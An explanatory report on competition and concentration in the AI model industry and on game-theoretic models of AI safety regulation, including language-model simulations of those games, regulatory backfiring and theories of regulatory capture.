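Competition normally lowers prices, but the calculation assumes that new firms leave the total margin unchanged. In the standard Cournot model, firms choose how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise. If the price falls in a straight line, each of n equal firms earns a margin of 4/(n + 1)² times a monopolist's. If a monopolist's margin would be $120 billion, four firms would earn $19.2 billion each and five would earn $13.3 billion each, so a fixed cost of $15 billion per firm leaves room for four firms instead of eight. If the margin doubles and the fixed cost quadruples, the limit is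 three. The smaller total margin also affects public finances. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, finds that opening concentrated AI markets can shrink the profits that governments might tax and share out.

If two developers sell interchangeable models and compete only on price, each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the other. The price falls to the cost of running a model, and neither developer recovers its training costs. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of late 2024 was close to this condition. Intense competition can therefore lead to concentration by driving out firms that cannot finance their losses.

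### Scarce computing power, data and talent

Computing power is the largest input to a new model, and analysts estimated in early 2024 that NVIDIA controlled 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres. A supplier with that much of the market can charge high prices, which increase the fixed cost, F. If chips make up half of F in the example above and their price rises by 20%, F increases from $15 billion to $16.5 billion and the limit falls from eight firms to seven.

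Newcomers may also pay more than established firms to run their models. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) compares the cost of moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data from a chip's memory, a step that often limits how fast a model can respond. A firm that buys new chips in 2026 pays about $0.174, which is 3.2 times the roughly $0.054 that an established firm pays on older chips whose purchase cost it has already absorbed. The ratio falls to about 2 with the 2027 generation of chips. The comparison exaggerates the obstacle in a growing market, since established firms must also buy new chips to serve additional customers.

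The importance of data is more disputed. Korinek and Vipra expected developers to run out of high-quality public text soon, which would favour companies with private data from search, email or social media. They also cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked the programs OpenAI uses to collect text. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the leading developers' data advantage is largely illusory, because they train mainly on web pages, books and code that any team can process. Developers can also train on AI-generated material, but producing it takes computing power, which is also scarce.

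Skilled researchers prefer employers with enough computing power for ambitious experiments, and they benefit from working alongside each other. A new firm often has to pay a premium to hire them away from leading firms. Training new researchers takes years, and universities have trouble keeping the people who would teach them. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

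### Market tipping

A market tips when an early lead brings advantages that enlarge it, until one or a few firms dominate. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with digital platforms, where many entrants lost money for years in the hope of being among the survivors. They examine four causes of tipping on platforms:

- Economies of scale and scope are similarly large in AI.
- Network effects, in which each new user makes a product more valuable to the others, are much weaker. One person gains little when another joins ChatGPT.
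- Developers can train models on data from their customers' use, but this is not the main source of better models. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can benefit if the value of extra data declines quickly enough.
- Habit keeps users with the product they already know in both kinds of market.

AI has a cause of concentration that platforms lack, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with a better model can use it to speed up research on the next one, so its lead may grow with each generation. Whether it does depends on how quickly further progress becomes harder. Rivals can also catch up if they learn from published research or buy access to the leader's best tools, so Korinek and Vipra suggest policies to guarantee both. In the extreme case, a model that could improve itself without human help might give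 its developer a monopoly.

### Vertical integration

A vertically integrated company operates at more than one stage of production. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains models and builds them into its office software. Integration can reduce prices, because separate firms would each add a profit margin. It can also allow foreclosure, in which a company denies its rivals an input or a route to customers. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra gave the example of Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models.

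Companies can achieve some of the same results by contract. In October 2024 OpenAI insisted that investors in its funding round not invest in its rivals. Earlier that year Microsoft had hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Antitrust authorities looked into the deal because it might have been a disguised takeover.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a provider that sells other companies access to its AI model and also competes with them through its own application. The provider can disadvantage these rivals without raising its price, for instance by giving them slower or less reliable service. The paper includes only one provider because many businesses build their software around a single supplier's tools, but programs that route requests among several suppliers are making it easier to switch.

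Some remedies for concentration conflict with safety. Korinek and Vipra favour open models as a source of competition, but consider it unacceptable to release those that pose severe dangers. They also accept that governments may have to limit competition if it leads developers to neglect safety.

### Competition by November 2024

The market became more competitive in the year after Vipra and Korinek warned of natural monopoly. By November 2024, sixteen developers had produced models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users choose the better of two answers. The leading models were close substitutes. OpenAI's best model had a 55% chance of beating Google's, which ranked second, and a 58% chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading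 developers' prices barely covered their running costs. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

Someone with enough money could therefore enter the market, but xAI's example does not show that entry was cheap or profitable. A better product also did not immediately bring customers. OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue when its technical lead had almost disappeared.

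### The leading developers in late 2026

Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year, or about $12.5 billion a quarter, and had barely changed in two months, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. *The Inference Bottleneck* counts Google as the third major supplier of AI models to businesses.

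Anthropic has also found it easier to raise money than OpenAI. It raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. It went public in November, raising another $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. If a developer of OpenAI's size has difficulty raising that sum, a newcomer without a wealthy backer is likely to find it harder.

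Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments. The $895 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although revenue is growing quickly and much of the spending is long-term.

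These multi-year contracts may give Anthropic a cost advantage over smaller rivals. The company says that computing power costs it "significantly more" under short-term contracts than under multi-year ones, and it mainly blames the short-term contracts for its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. A newcomer that cannot make multi-year commitments would have to rely on short-term ones. Anthropic still faces price competition, and price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

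Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters. The best of these models are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many suppliers. This figure excludes customers who buy directly from a developer. It shows that many users accept these models when switching is easy, but does not measure their share of the industry's revenue.

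### Concentration along the supply chain

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market score 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. The eight equal firms in the entry calculation above would score 1,250. The US threshold of 1,800 falls between the scores for five equal firms (2,000) and six (about 1,667).

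Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for each stage of AI production, as of July 2026. For minerals, the shares are for countries instead of firms.

| Stage | Largest suppliers | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% for the largest | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 | 4.9 |
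| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | about 57% for the largest of three | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% for China | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Production of gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% for China | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% for ASML | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Concentration generally increases from the finished model back to chip production and raw materials. The scores are lower bounds because Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small suppliers that the sources do not list separately. The packaging score of 8,100, for example, includes only TSMC's 90% share, squared.

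The concentration index for AI models depends heavily on what the analyst counts. It is only about 490 when based on the number of frontier models each developer released in 2025. The index is much higher when models are grouped by the developer's home country, and it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026 because nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China.

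Revenue might give yet another result. Anthropic's $17 billion a quarter and OpenAI's $12.5 billion would put the index above 1,800 unless all other developers together earned more than about $20 billion a quarter. This holds even if the other revenue were spread among many tiny firms. The result is approximate because OpenAI's figure is a rate based on recent sales, but it shows why the low score from OpenRouter does not settle whether the market is concentrated.

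A supplier with a high score could do harm by raising prices or by cutting off supply, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Akimitsu shows that a 1% increase in an input's price raises the cost of the final product by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large price increase would hardly matter, but a complete loss of supply could stop production. Computing chips are a large part of an AI developer's cost, so developers are vulnerable to both high prices and shortages. Antitrust authorities have little power over foreign suppliers, and governments rely more on export controls and industrial policy.

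### Lasting oligopoly or continued entry

The OECD found strong signs of competition in AI models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers offering language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and the number of such models rose from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers whose models offer the best performance available at their price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually keeps that position for only a few months.

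Even so, the OECD describes the market as highly oligopolistic and expects the risks to competition to grow. A few companies control the chips, cloud services and data that developers need, and some of them also sell AI products. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. The count of 47 developers does not show how many could afford to train a leading model at that level of spending.

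The best evidence that new firms can keep entering the field comes from developers that match the leaders at much lower cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in April 2024 that training a frontier model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek then matched or exceeded the reasoning ability of OpenAI's o1 with its R1 model, at a reported training cost of less than $6 million. Such figures usually cover only the final training run, not earlier experiments. DeepSeek also followed a path that OpenAI had already shown to be possible, so its success is better evidence about the cost of catching up than about the cost of taking the lead.

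Falling prices are ambiguous evidence of competition, because an established firm may use low prices to keep new firms out. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses an established developer facing a possible entrant that must pay a fixed cost to join the market. The established firm can keep the entrant out by committing to a low price, for instance in a long contract. It can also keep the entrant out by making its first model less open, and then charge the full monopoly price.

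On present evidence, a small group of developers will most likely occupy the frontier over the next few years, while other firms will find it much easier to enter the market with less capable models. Vipra and Korinek predicted this division in 2023. The frontier group's power over prices depends on how many customers need the best available model and on whether the group shrinks. The following measurements would help distinguish a lasting oligopoly from continued entry.

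| Measurement | Suggests a lasting oligopoly | Suggests continued entry |
|---|---|---|
| Industry margin and the cost of staying at the frontier | The cost grows faster | The margin grows faster |
| Leaders' profits after all training costs | High for years, with no new rivals | High profits attract rivals and then fall |
| Time open-weight models take to match the leaders on paid work | Lengthens | Stays at a few months or shortens |
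| Customers' response to a better rival model | Most stay with their supplier | Much of their spending moves within months |
| Newcomers' computing costs relative to the leaders' | Remain about twice as high | Approach the same level |
| The leader's technical advantage | Widens with each generation | Rivals close the gap after each release |

The available figures cover only part of this list. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and some charitable costs, fell from 19% to 15% between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is a modest profit under strong price competition, but two quarters are too few to show whether it will last. The cost of staying at the frontier is harder to establish because developers would have to separate spending on research and training from spending on serving customers.

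## When regulation improves safety and when it backfires

A safety rule can make hasty development unprofitable through fines, but only if someone enforces it. Evolutionary games between users, developers and regulators model when enforcement benefits the regulator. In a separate model of two firms in a supply chain, the effect of a rule depends on which firm it binds, and a weak rule on the wrong firm can leave products less safe than no rule at all.

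### Users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) introduced the game that Buscemi and colleagues later gave to language models. Each round has one user, one developer and one regulator. The user either trusts and adopts the AI system or declines it. The developer follows or ignores the safety rules, and the regulator enforces them or is lax.

With Buscemi and colleagues' values, a user gains 4 from adopting a safe product, and the developer and regulator each gain 4 from any adoption. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and enforcement costs the regulator k, which is either 0.5 or 5. If a user adopts an unsafe product, an enforcing regulator always catches the developer, who pays a fine of 1.5. The regulator spends another 0.5 on imposing the fine and receives a reward, w, from the government. An unsafe product is worth either 0.8 to the user or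 −0.4, which means it does net harm. The table shows the payoffs when unsafe products do harm and k is 0.5.

| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Trusts | Safe | Lax | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Trusts | Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 + w |
| Trusts | Unsafe | Lax | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |
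| Declines | Safe | Enforces | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Declines | Safe | Lax | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Declines | Unsafe | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Declines | Unsafe | Lax | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strategies spread by imitation. Occasionally, a player compares its average payoff with that of a random member of its own population. If the other player earns d more, the first copies its strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where β measures how strongly payoffs guide the choice. When β is zero, the probability is one half regardless of payoffs, and when β is very large, players almost always copy the higher earner. *Both eyes open* (2023), which uses the same method to study a market for regulatory services, justifies the method by arguing that regulators and AI companies will probably spend some time learning whose behaviour to copy.

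### One round of the game

Suppose that 80% of users trust AI, half of developers are safe, half of regulators enforce the rules, and the government pays no reward.

- A trusting user meets a safe developer half the time, so trust earns 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.8 on average. Declining earns 0.
- A safe developer sells to 80% of users and always pays for safety, so it earns 3.2 − 0.5 = 2.7. An unsafe one also sells to 80% but pays the fine in 40% of rounds, when the user trusts and the regulator enforces. It earns 3.2 − 0.6 = 2.6.
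- A lax regulator earns 3.2. An enforcing one pays 0.5 in every round and another 0.5 in the 40% of rounds when it fines someone, so it earns 2.5.

Trust and safe development therefore spread temporarily, while enforcement declines. At β = 0.1, the value that Alalawi and colleagues use for populations of 100, an enforcing regulator that compares itself with a lax one copies it 51.7% of the time, while a lax regulator copies an enforcing one 48.3% of the time. The difference is small, but it accumulates over many comparisons.

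For very large populations, the model uses an equation in which each share changes at the rate share × (1 − share) × payoff difference. After 0.1 units of time, the share of trusting users has risen from 80% to about 83%, the share of safe developers has barely changed, and the share of enforcing regulators has fallen from 50% to about 48%. Safe development has the higher payoff only while the share of trusting users multiplied by the share of enforcing regulators exceeds one third (0.5/1.5). Once enforcement has fallen far enough, the share of safe developers also starts to fall.

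A larger fine cannot prevent this decline because it is not part of the regulator's payoff. Lax regulators earn more whatever the other players do. If unsafe products still benefit users, users end up adopting them. If unsafe products do harm, trust collapses once fewer than about 9% of developers are safe, and nobody adopts AI.

### Rewards for catching unsafe developers

A reward gives regulators a reason to enforce the rules, but only while there are enough offenders to catch. A regulator earns more by enforcing than by being lax when the share of trusting users, multiplied by the share of unsafe developers, exceeds k/(w − 0.5). With a reward of 2 and cheap enforcement, this threshold is one third. In the example above, the product is 0.4, so an enforcing regulator now earns 3.3 and a lax one 3.2.

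When regulation makes developers safer, regulators catch fewer unsafe ones and stop enforcing. Unsafe development then returns until enforcement becomes worthwhile again. Alalawi and colleagues found that some starting points lead to this endless cycle, while others lead to a society without trust, safety or enforcement.

In this model, rewarding regulators for results improves safety more than raising fines on developers. When every user trusts AI, the share of enforcing regulators over the cycle averages 0.5 divided by the fine, and the share of unsafe developers averages k/(w − 0.5), where w is the regulator's reward. With a fine of 1.5 and a reward of 2, both averages are one third. Doubling the fine halves average enforcement, because less enforcement is then enough to deter developers, but a third of developers remain unsafe on average. Raising the reward from 2 to 3.5 reduces the unsafe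 share to one sixth.

The cycle continues only if users keep trusting AI. Alalawi and colleagues modeled populations of 100 in which players occasionally change strategy at random. They found that users never adopted AI if unsafe products harmed them, however large the reward.

These pessimistic results follow partly from the assumption that a regulator loses nothing when unsafe AI spreads. *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that a government that fails to regulate loses something, such as public trust. In this game, the government gains from regulating whenever the benefits plus the avoided loss exceed the cost, even if every firm is already honest, so a regulator with that incentive does not relax when compliance improves. Whether real agencies behave this way depends on whether voters and ministers hold them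 responsible for harm, which neither model explains.

### Users who judge the regulator

Alalawi and colleagues also consider conditional trust, in which users know each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules. A lax regulator then loses the payoff of 4 it would have received from adoption, even when there are no offenders to catch.

A society in which users trust, developers are safe and regulators enforce is stable when the fine exceeds the cost of safety and the regulator's income from adoption exceeds the cost of enforcement. Both conditions hold in the low-cost enforcement case, because the fine is 1.5 and safety costs 0.5, while the regulator's income is 4 and enforcement costs 0.5. Regulation can then work without a reward for catching offenders, but only if enough users are attentive. In that case, enforcement becomes worthwhile for regulators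 once between an eighth and a seventh of users trust conditionally, depending on how many developers are unsafe.

If enforcement costs a regulator 5 and adoption earns it only 4, the regulator loses money by enforcing, and conditional trust fails. Conditional trust can even make users worse off. When an unsafe product is still worth 0.8 to them, users who would have adopted it unconditionally now forgo that benefit because the regulator is lax.

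Regulating frontier AI may well be expensive, because testing the most capable models takes computing power and skilled researchers, and public bodies have to compete with developers for both. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess AI and help users learn which regulators' methods are reliable, although in their model users get this information free. *Trust or Check?* concludes that monitoring must be cheap, or AI companies can shift more and more risk onto their users.

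### What journalists and commentators change

Journalists could supply the information that conditional trust requires, but they have their own costs and incentives. *Media and responsible AI governance* adds commentators to the game, and users either follow a commentator's recommendation or never adopt AI. A commentator can investigate, which guarantees a correct recommendation, or guess and be wrong with probability p. The commentator gains b in reputation for a correct recommendation and loses 1 for a wrong one.

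If all users follow recommendations, investigating is worthwhile for a commentator when p(b + 1) exceeds the cost, where p is the chance that a guess would be wrong and b is the reward for accuracy. If guesses are wrong half the time, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile for any positive b, while one that costs 5 is worthwhile only if b exceeds 9. Accurate reporting therefore disappears when investigations are costly and users do not reward accuracy.

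The effect on developers depends on whom the commentators investigate. If they investigate developers, an unsafe developer sells nothing and a safe one earns 3.5. Safe development is then stable without any enforcement, provided that investigating is worthwhile for the commentators and a sale earns more than safe development costs. Regulators become lax because enforcement only adds to their costs. If the commentators investigate regulators, both conditions for conditional trust still apply, and investigating must also be worthwhile for the commentators.

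Reporting on developers is more effective in this model because losing a sale costs a developer 4, while the fine is 1.5. In practice, though, journalists may find it easier to discover whether an agency carries out inspections than whether an AI model is safe.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) removes the regulator from its model and allows reporters to make mistakes. It mentions two cases in which coverage changed a company's conduct. Google corrected an AI search feature that had suggested putting glue on pizza. After the news site Vox exposed contract terms that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, OpenAI dropped them.

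In their model, users can pay for investigative reporting that is right with probability q, follow a free source that guesses, or decide without either. Suppose a sale earns the developer 0.4 and safety costs it 0.1. Safe development pays when the share of users who follow the investigative source, multiplied by 0.4 × (2q − 1), exceeds 0.1. If q is 90%, just over 31% of users must follow that source. If q is below 62.5%, the reports are too unreliable to make safety pay even when everyone follows them.

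Here too, success weakens the incentives that produced it. Suppose a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and pays 0.05 for the investigative source. Once more than about 88% of developers are safe, users do better by adopting every product without paying for the source. Unsafe developers then exploit this trust until accurate reporting is worth paying for again.

The outcome also depends on the starting point. In one example, a population that started with 50% safe developers entered a lasting cycle, but one that started with 45% ended with only unsafe developers and no users. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues calculated the outcome from 1,172,286 starting points and found that 38.6% led to this collapse. In simulations with smaller populations, where players sometimes tried new strategies at random, safe development could recover.

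Media pressure works in these models because users refuse products that would harm them. It therefore gives developers no reason to prevent harm to other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack by someone else's AI system. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also leave out biased reporting and users who follow several sources.

### Where language models depart from the theory

GPT-4o and Mistral Large reacted to conditional trust in opposite ways, and both responded less to the cost of enforcement than the theory predicts. The table summarises the single-round games that Buscemi and colleagues ran.

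| Users' trust and cost of enforcement | Evolutionary theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, cheap | Mostly unsafe development and lax regulators | Users mostly decline; regulators often enforce | Close to GPT-4o |
| Unconditional, expensive | Mostly unsafe development and lax regulators | Users mostly decline; regulators still sometimes enforce | Mostly trust, safety and enforcement |
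| Conditional, cheap | Trust, safety and enforcement | Mostly trust, safety and enforcement | Mostly no trust, safety or enforcement |
| Conditional, expensive | Little safe development | Mostly trust, safety and enforcement | Mostly no trust, safety or enforcement |

Regulators played by GPT-4o enforced more often when more developers were unsafe, as the theory predicts for regulators who receive a reward. But they also enforced when enforcement cost 5, which was more than their whole income from adoption. Mistral Large kept cooperating at that cost when trust was unconditional. It stopped cooperating when trust was conditional, even where the theory predicts that all three players should cooperate.

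The models also played ten rounds in a row without conditional trust. When GPT-4o played the roles, developers and regulators cooperated at first but less over time, while users stayed distrustful throughout. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell in the first few rounds and then recovered. The theory has no counterpart to these patterns, because its players copy successful strangers and do not respond to what the same opponents did earlier.

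Telling a player in one line to act as a character, such as a strict or lenient regulator, could also change the result. When Buscemi and colleagues did this to one player at a time in the game with cheap enforcement and conditional trust, both models mostly settled on no trust, unsafe development and lax regulation. GPT-4o had matched the theory in that game without characters, so the match was fragile. The researchers suggest that the models mix the stated payoffs with attitudes from their training data, but they did not test this.

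The same two language models played two versions of the four-player game. When commentators investigated developers, the models playing regulators were always lax and most developers were safe, as the theory in *Media and responsible AI governance* predicts. The theory predicts more enforcement when commentators investigate regulators, but in that version the regulators stayed mostly lax and developers were less safe than in the first.

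*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) tests six newer families of language models in a game with a manager who can punish free riders. It introduces manager wages, weaker oversight and elections one at a time, so it could show more clearly which of these incentives affects an enforcer's behaviour.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

In the games above, the developer is a single firm, but many AI products are built by two, a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model to a particular field. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both firms.

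The regulator moves first, and then the firms agree on how to split their revenue. The developer chooses a safety level g at a cost of g². The specialist raises it to a final level s at a cost of (s − g)². In the simplest version, customers pay more for safer products, so revenue equals s. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the specialist and the developer each add safety until the next small improvement costs as much as their half of the extra revenue. Each stops after adding 0.25, so final safety is 0.5 and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

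Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4 but sets no minimum for the developer. This rule lowers safety in three steps, even though the unregulated product already exceeds 0.4.

1. If the developer does nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.4 itself. This costs 0.16 and brings it 0.2 in revenue. It earns only 0.04, but that is still better than walking away.
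2. The developer can predict this. By doing nothing, it receives 0.2 without any cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before.
3. The developer therefore stops investing in safety. The specialist does the minimum, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

Without the rule, a developer that did nothing would receive only 0.125, because the specialist would add 0.25 and stop. The rule guarantees that the specialist will do more, and the developer takes advantage of that.

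When revenue is split equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Below 0.375, the developer would earn less by relying on the rule than by investing as before. If the developer receives only a fifth of the revenue, the harmful range shrinks to 0.45–0.5, because the developer gains less from saving the cost of safety.

Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs rise with the square of effort, as they do here, some weak rule on the specialist backfires under every split that gives both firms a share. In their worked example, a minimum of 0.49 reduces safety from 0.50 to 0.49. That example assumes the firms choose the split that maximises their combined profit, so the size of the fall may differ under other splits.

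### When a stronger rule benefits both firms

The model gives very different results when the regulator raises the minimum or applies it to the developer as well. The figures below again assume an equal split.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist at least 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
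| Specialist at least 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer at least 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer at least 0.5 and specialist at least 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule on the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer invests just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing and takes all the profit. A rule on the developer alone also raises safety, mostly at the developer's expense. When the regulator sets a minimum for both, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation.

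Both firms gain because each firm's investment raises the other's revenue. Without the rule, each firm invests too little because it pays the whole cost of extra safety but keeps only half the revenue. They could promise each other to invest more, but once the developer has invested, the specialist earns more by breaking its promise and adding only 0.25. The rule makes both promises credible, and in this example it requires the investments that maximise the firms' combined profit.

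The regulator could raise the minimums further before either firm did worse than with no rule. With minimums of 0.75 for the developer and 1.5 for the specialist, each firm earns 0.1875, the same as with no rule, and the product is three times as safe. So in this model, firms can have an honest reason to ask for a rule that also protects the public.

### How far the result applies

Laufer and colleagues checked whether regulation can still backfire when firms choose both safety and performance. They solved 49,686 cases with different rules and revenue splits. Regulation again backfired when the safety minimum was slightly below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist. Rules that benefited both firms placed roughly equal demands on each. In another example with three specialists, a rule on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of their fields, and adding a minimum for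 the developer prevented this.

The model assumes that the regulator knows how safe each product is and that enforcement deters every firm from breaking the rule. If regulators are as lax as in the evolutionary games, a minimum safety standard changes little, and the developer can't count on the specialist to comply. For regulation to backfire, the specialist must also be able to do at least some of the safety work that the developer leaves undone. If only the developer can remove a danger from the underlying AI model, it cannot leave that task to the specialist.

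Firms might also solve part of the problem by contract. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), one developer supplies a model to several competing firms. The firms bear all the costs of unsafe behaviour, because it is difficult to hold the developer directly responsible for how others adapt and use its model. They can train a safer model themselves or pay the developer for more safety training. Paying the developer gives it a reason to invest in safety, but the firms must be able to check what they have bought.

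The European Union's AI Act divides duties along a similar chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models from firms that build systems on them and organisations that use those systems. If a firm changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the firm takes on the provider's legal duties, and the original provider must cooperate with it. This avoids placing the whole burden on the specialist. It also reflects a limit on rules for developers, who cannot foresee every risk that will arise once someone connects their model to particular tools. But the law does not measure safety on a single numerical scale, so the formal model cannot show whether the law's requirements are strong enough.

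### If the industry could choose the regulator's rewards

The main limitation of all these models is that the industry cannot influence the rules. In the evolutionary games, regulators respond to costs and rewards that the modeller has fixed. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the regulator has no payoff and announces a minimum.

In that model, each firm would prefer a rule that binds the other. With an equal split, the developer earns 0.414 when only the specialist must reach 1, compared with 0.25 when both face a minimum. If the choice were between no rule and a minimum of 0.4 for the specialist, the developer would campaign for the minimum, even though it makes the product less safe.

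In the evolutionary game, firms could stop enforcement without bribing anyone. When the cost of enforcement, k, is 0.5, a reward of 2 makes it worthwhile for regulators to pursue unsafe developers. If lobbying reduced the reward to less than 1, enforcement would never be worthwhile. Firms could achieve the same result by withholding evidence until k rose above 1.5.

Raising fines can backfire by making bribery worthwhile. A regulator that has already caught an unsafe developer gains 1.5 by punishing it, a reward of 2 minus the 0.5 it costs to impose the fine. The developer would pay up to 1.5 to escape, so no bribe leaves both better off. If the government doubles the fine to 3, any bribe between 1.5 and 3 benefits both. *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (2013) finds the same tendency in a more general game of cooperation, where harsher punishment by an institution led to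 more corruption. *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (2019) describes earlier models in which bribes cancel the benefits of costly punishment.

*Corporations and Regulators* (2013) points out that a regulator who expects no reward for doing a firm a favour has no reason to take the risk. Capture therefore also depends on some continuing relationship or understanding between the two, which a single round of these games does not model.

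Conditional trust offers some protection, because a developer gains nothing from a lax regulator if users notice and refuse to buy. This works only while users can tell which regulators are lax. An industry facing such users would gain more by influencing what they learn about the regulator than by paying the regulator to be lax.

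## How an industry comes to steer its regulator

Economists have two main theories of how firms shape the rules that the models above take as fixed. George Stigler argued that an industry wins favourable rules because it organises better than the public that pays for them. In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's theory, the firm pays the regulator to keep quiet about something the legislature does not know.

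### Stigler: small groups with large stakes

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something industries demand and politicians supply. Governments have a legal power to coerce that private firms lack, and an industry can profit by directing that power. In return, it offers political parties votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. Stigler concludes that industries usually acquire their own regulation and benefit most from it. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now associate the idea with him.

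Suppose a rule would cost 100 million customers $5 each per year and earn five firms $60 million each. The public would lose $500 million and the firms would gain $300 million, so the rule would do more harm than good. But the time a customer would need to study the rule is worth more than $5, while each firm can afford a team of lobbyists. Voters also choose representatives who decide on hundreds of issues, so hardly anyone will change their vote over $5.

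The number of firms also matters, because every firm benefits from a successful campaign whether or not it helped pay for it. If the campaign costs $20 million, any one of the five firms could fund it alone and still gain $40 million. If 500 firms shared the same $300 million, each would gain only $600,000, so none would fund the campaign alone. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson.

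Stigler expects any industry with enough political power to try to control entry, because newcomers would otherwise claim a share of any money the government gave it. His main example is the US quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. He argues that refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to share it with every company that entered the business. Control over entry is one of four favours that he thinks industries seek. The last column of the table gives possible counterparts in AI.

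| Favour | Stigler's example | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $1.5 billion in airmail subsidies for US airlines up to 1968 | Public funding for data centres |
| Control of entry | No new major airline since the US created its aviation regulator in 1938 | A licence to train frontier models |
| Action against substitutes, or support for complementary products | Butter producers want less margarine and more bread | Limits on open-weight models, or subsidised electricity |
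| Fixed prices | A ban on paying interest on current accounts | A minimum price for access to models |

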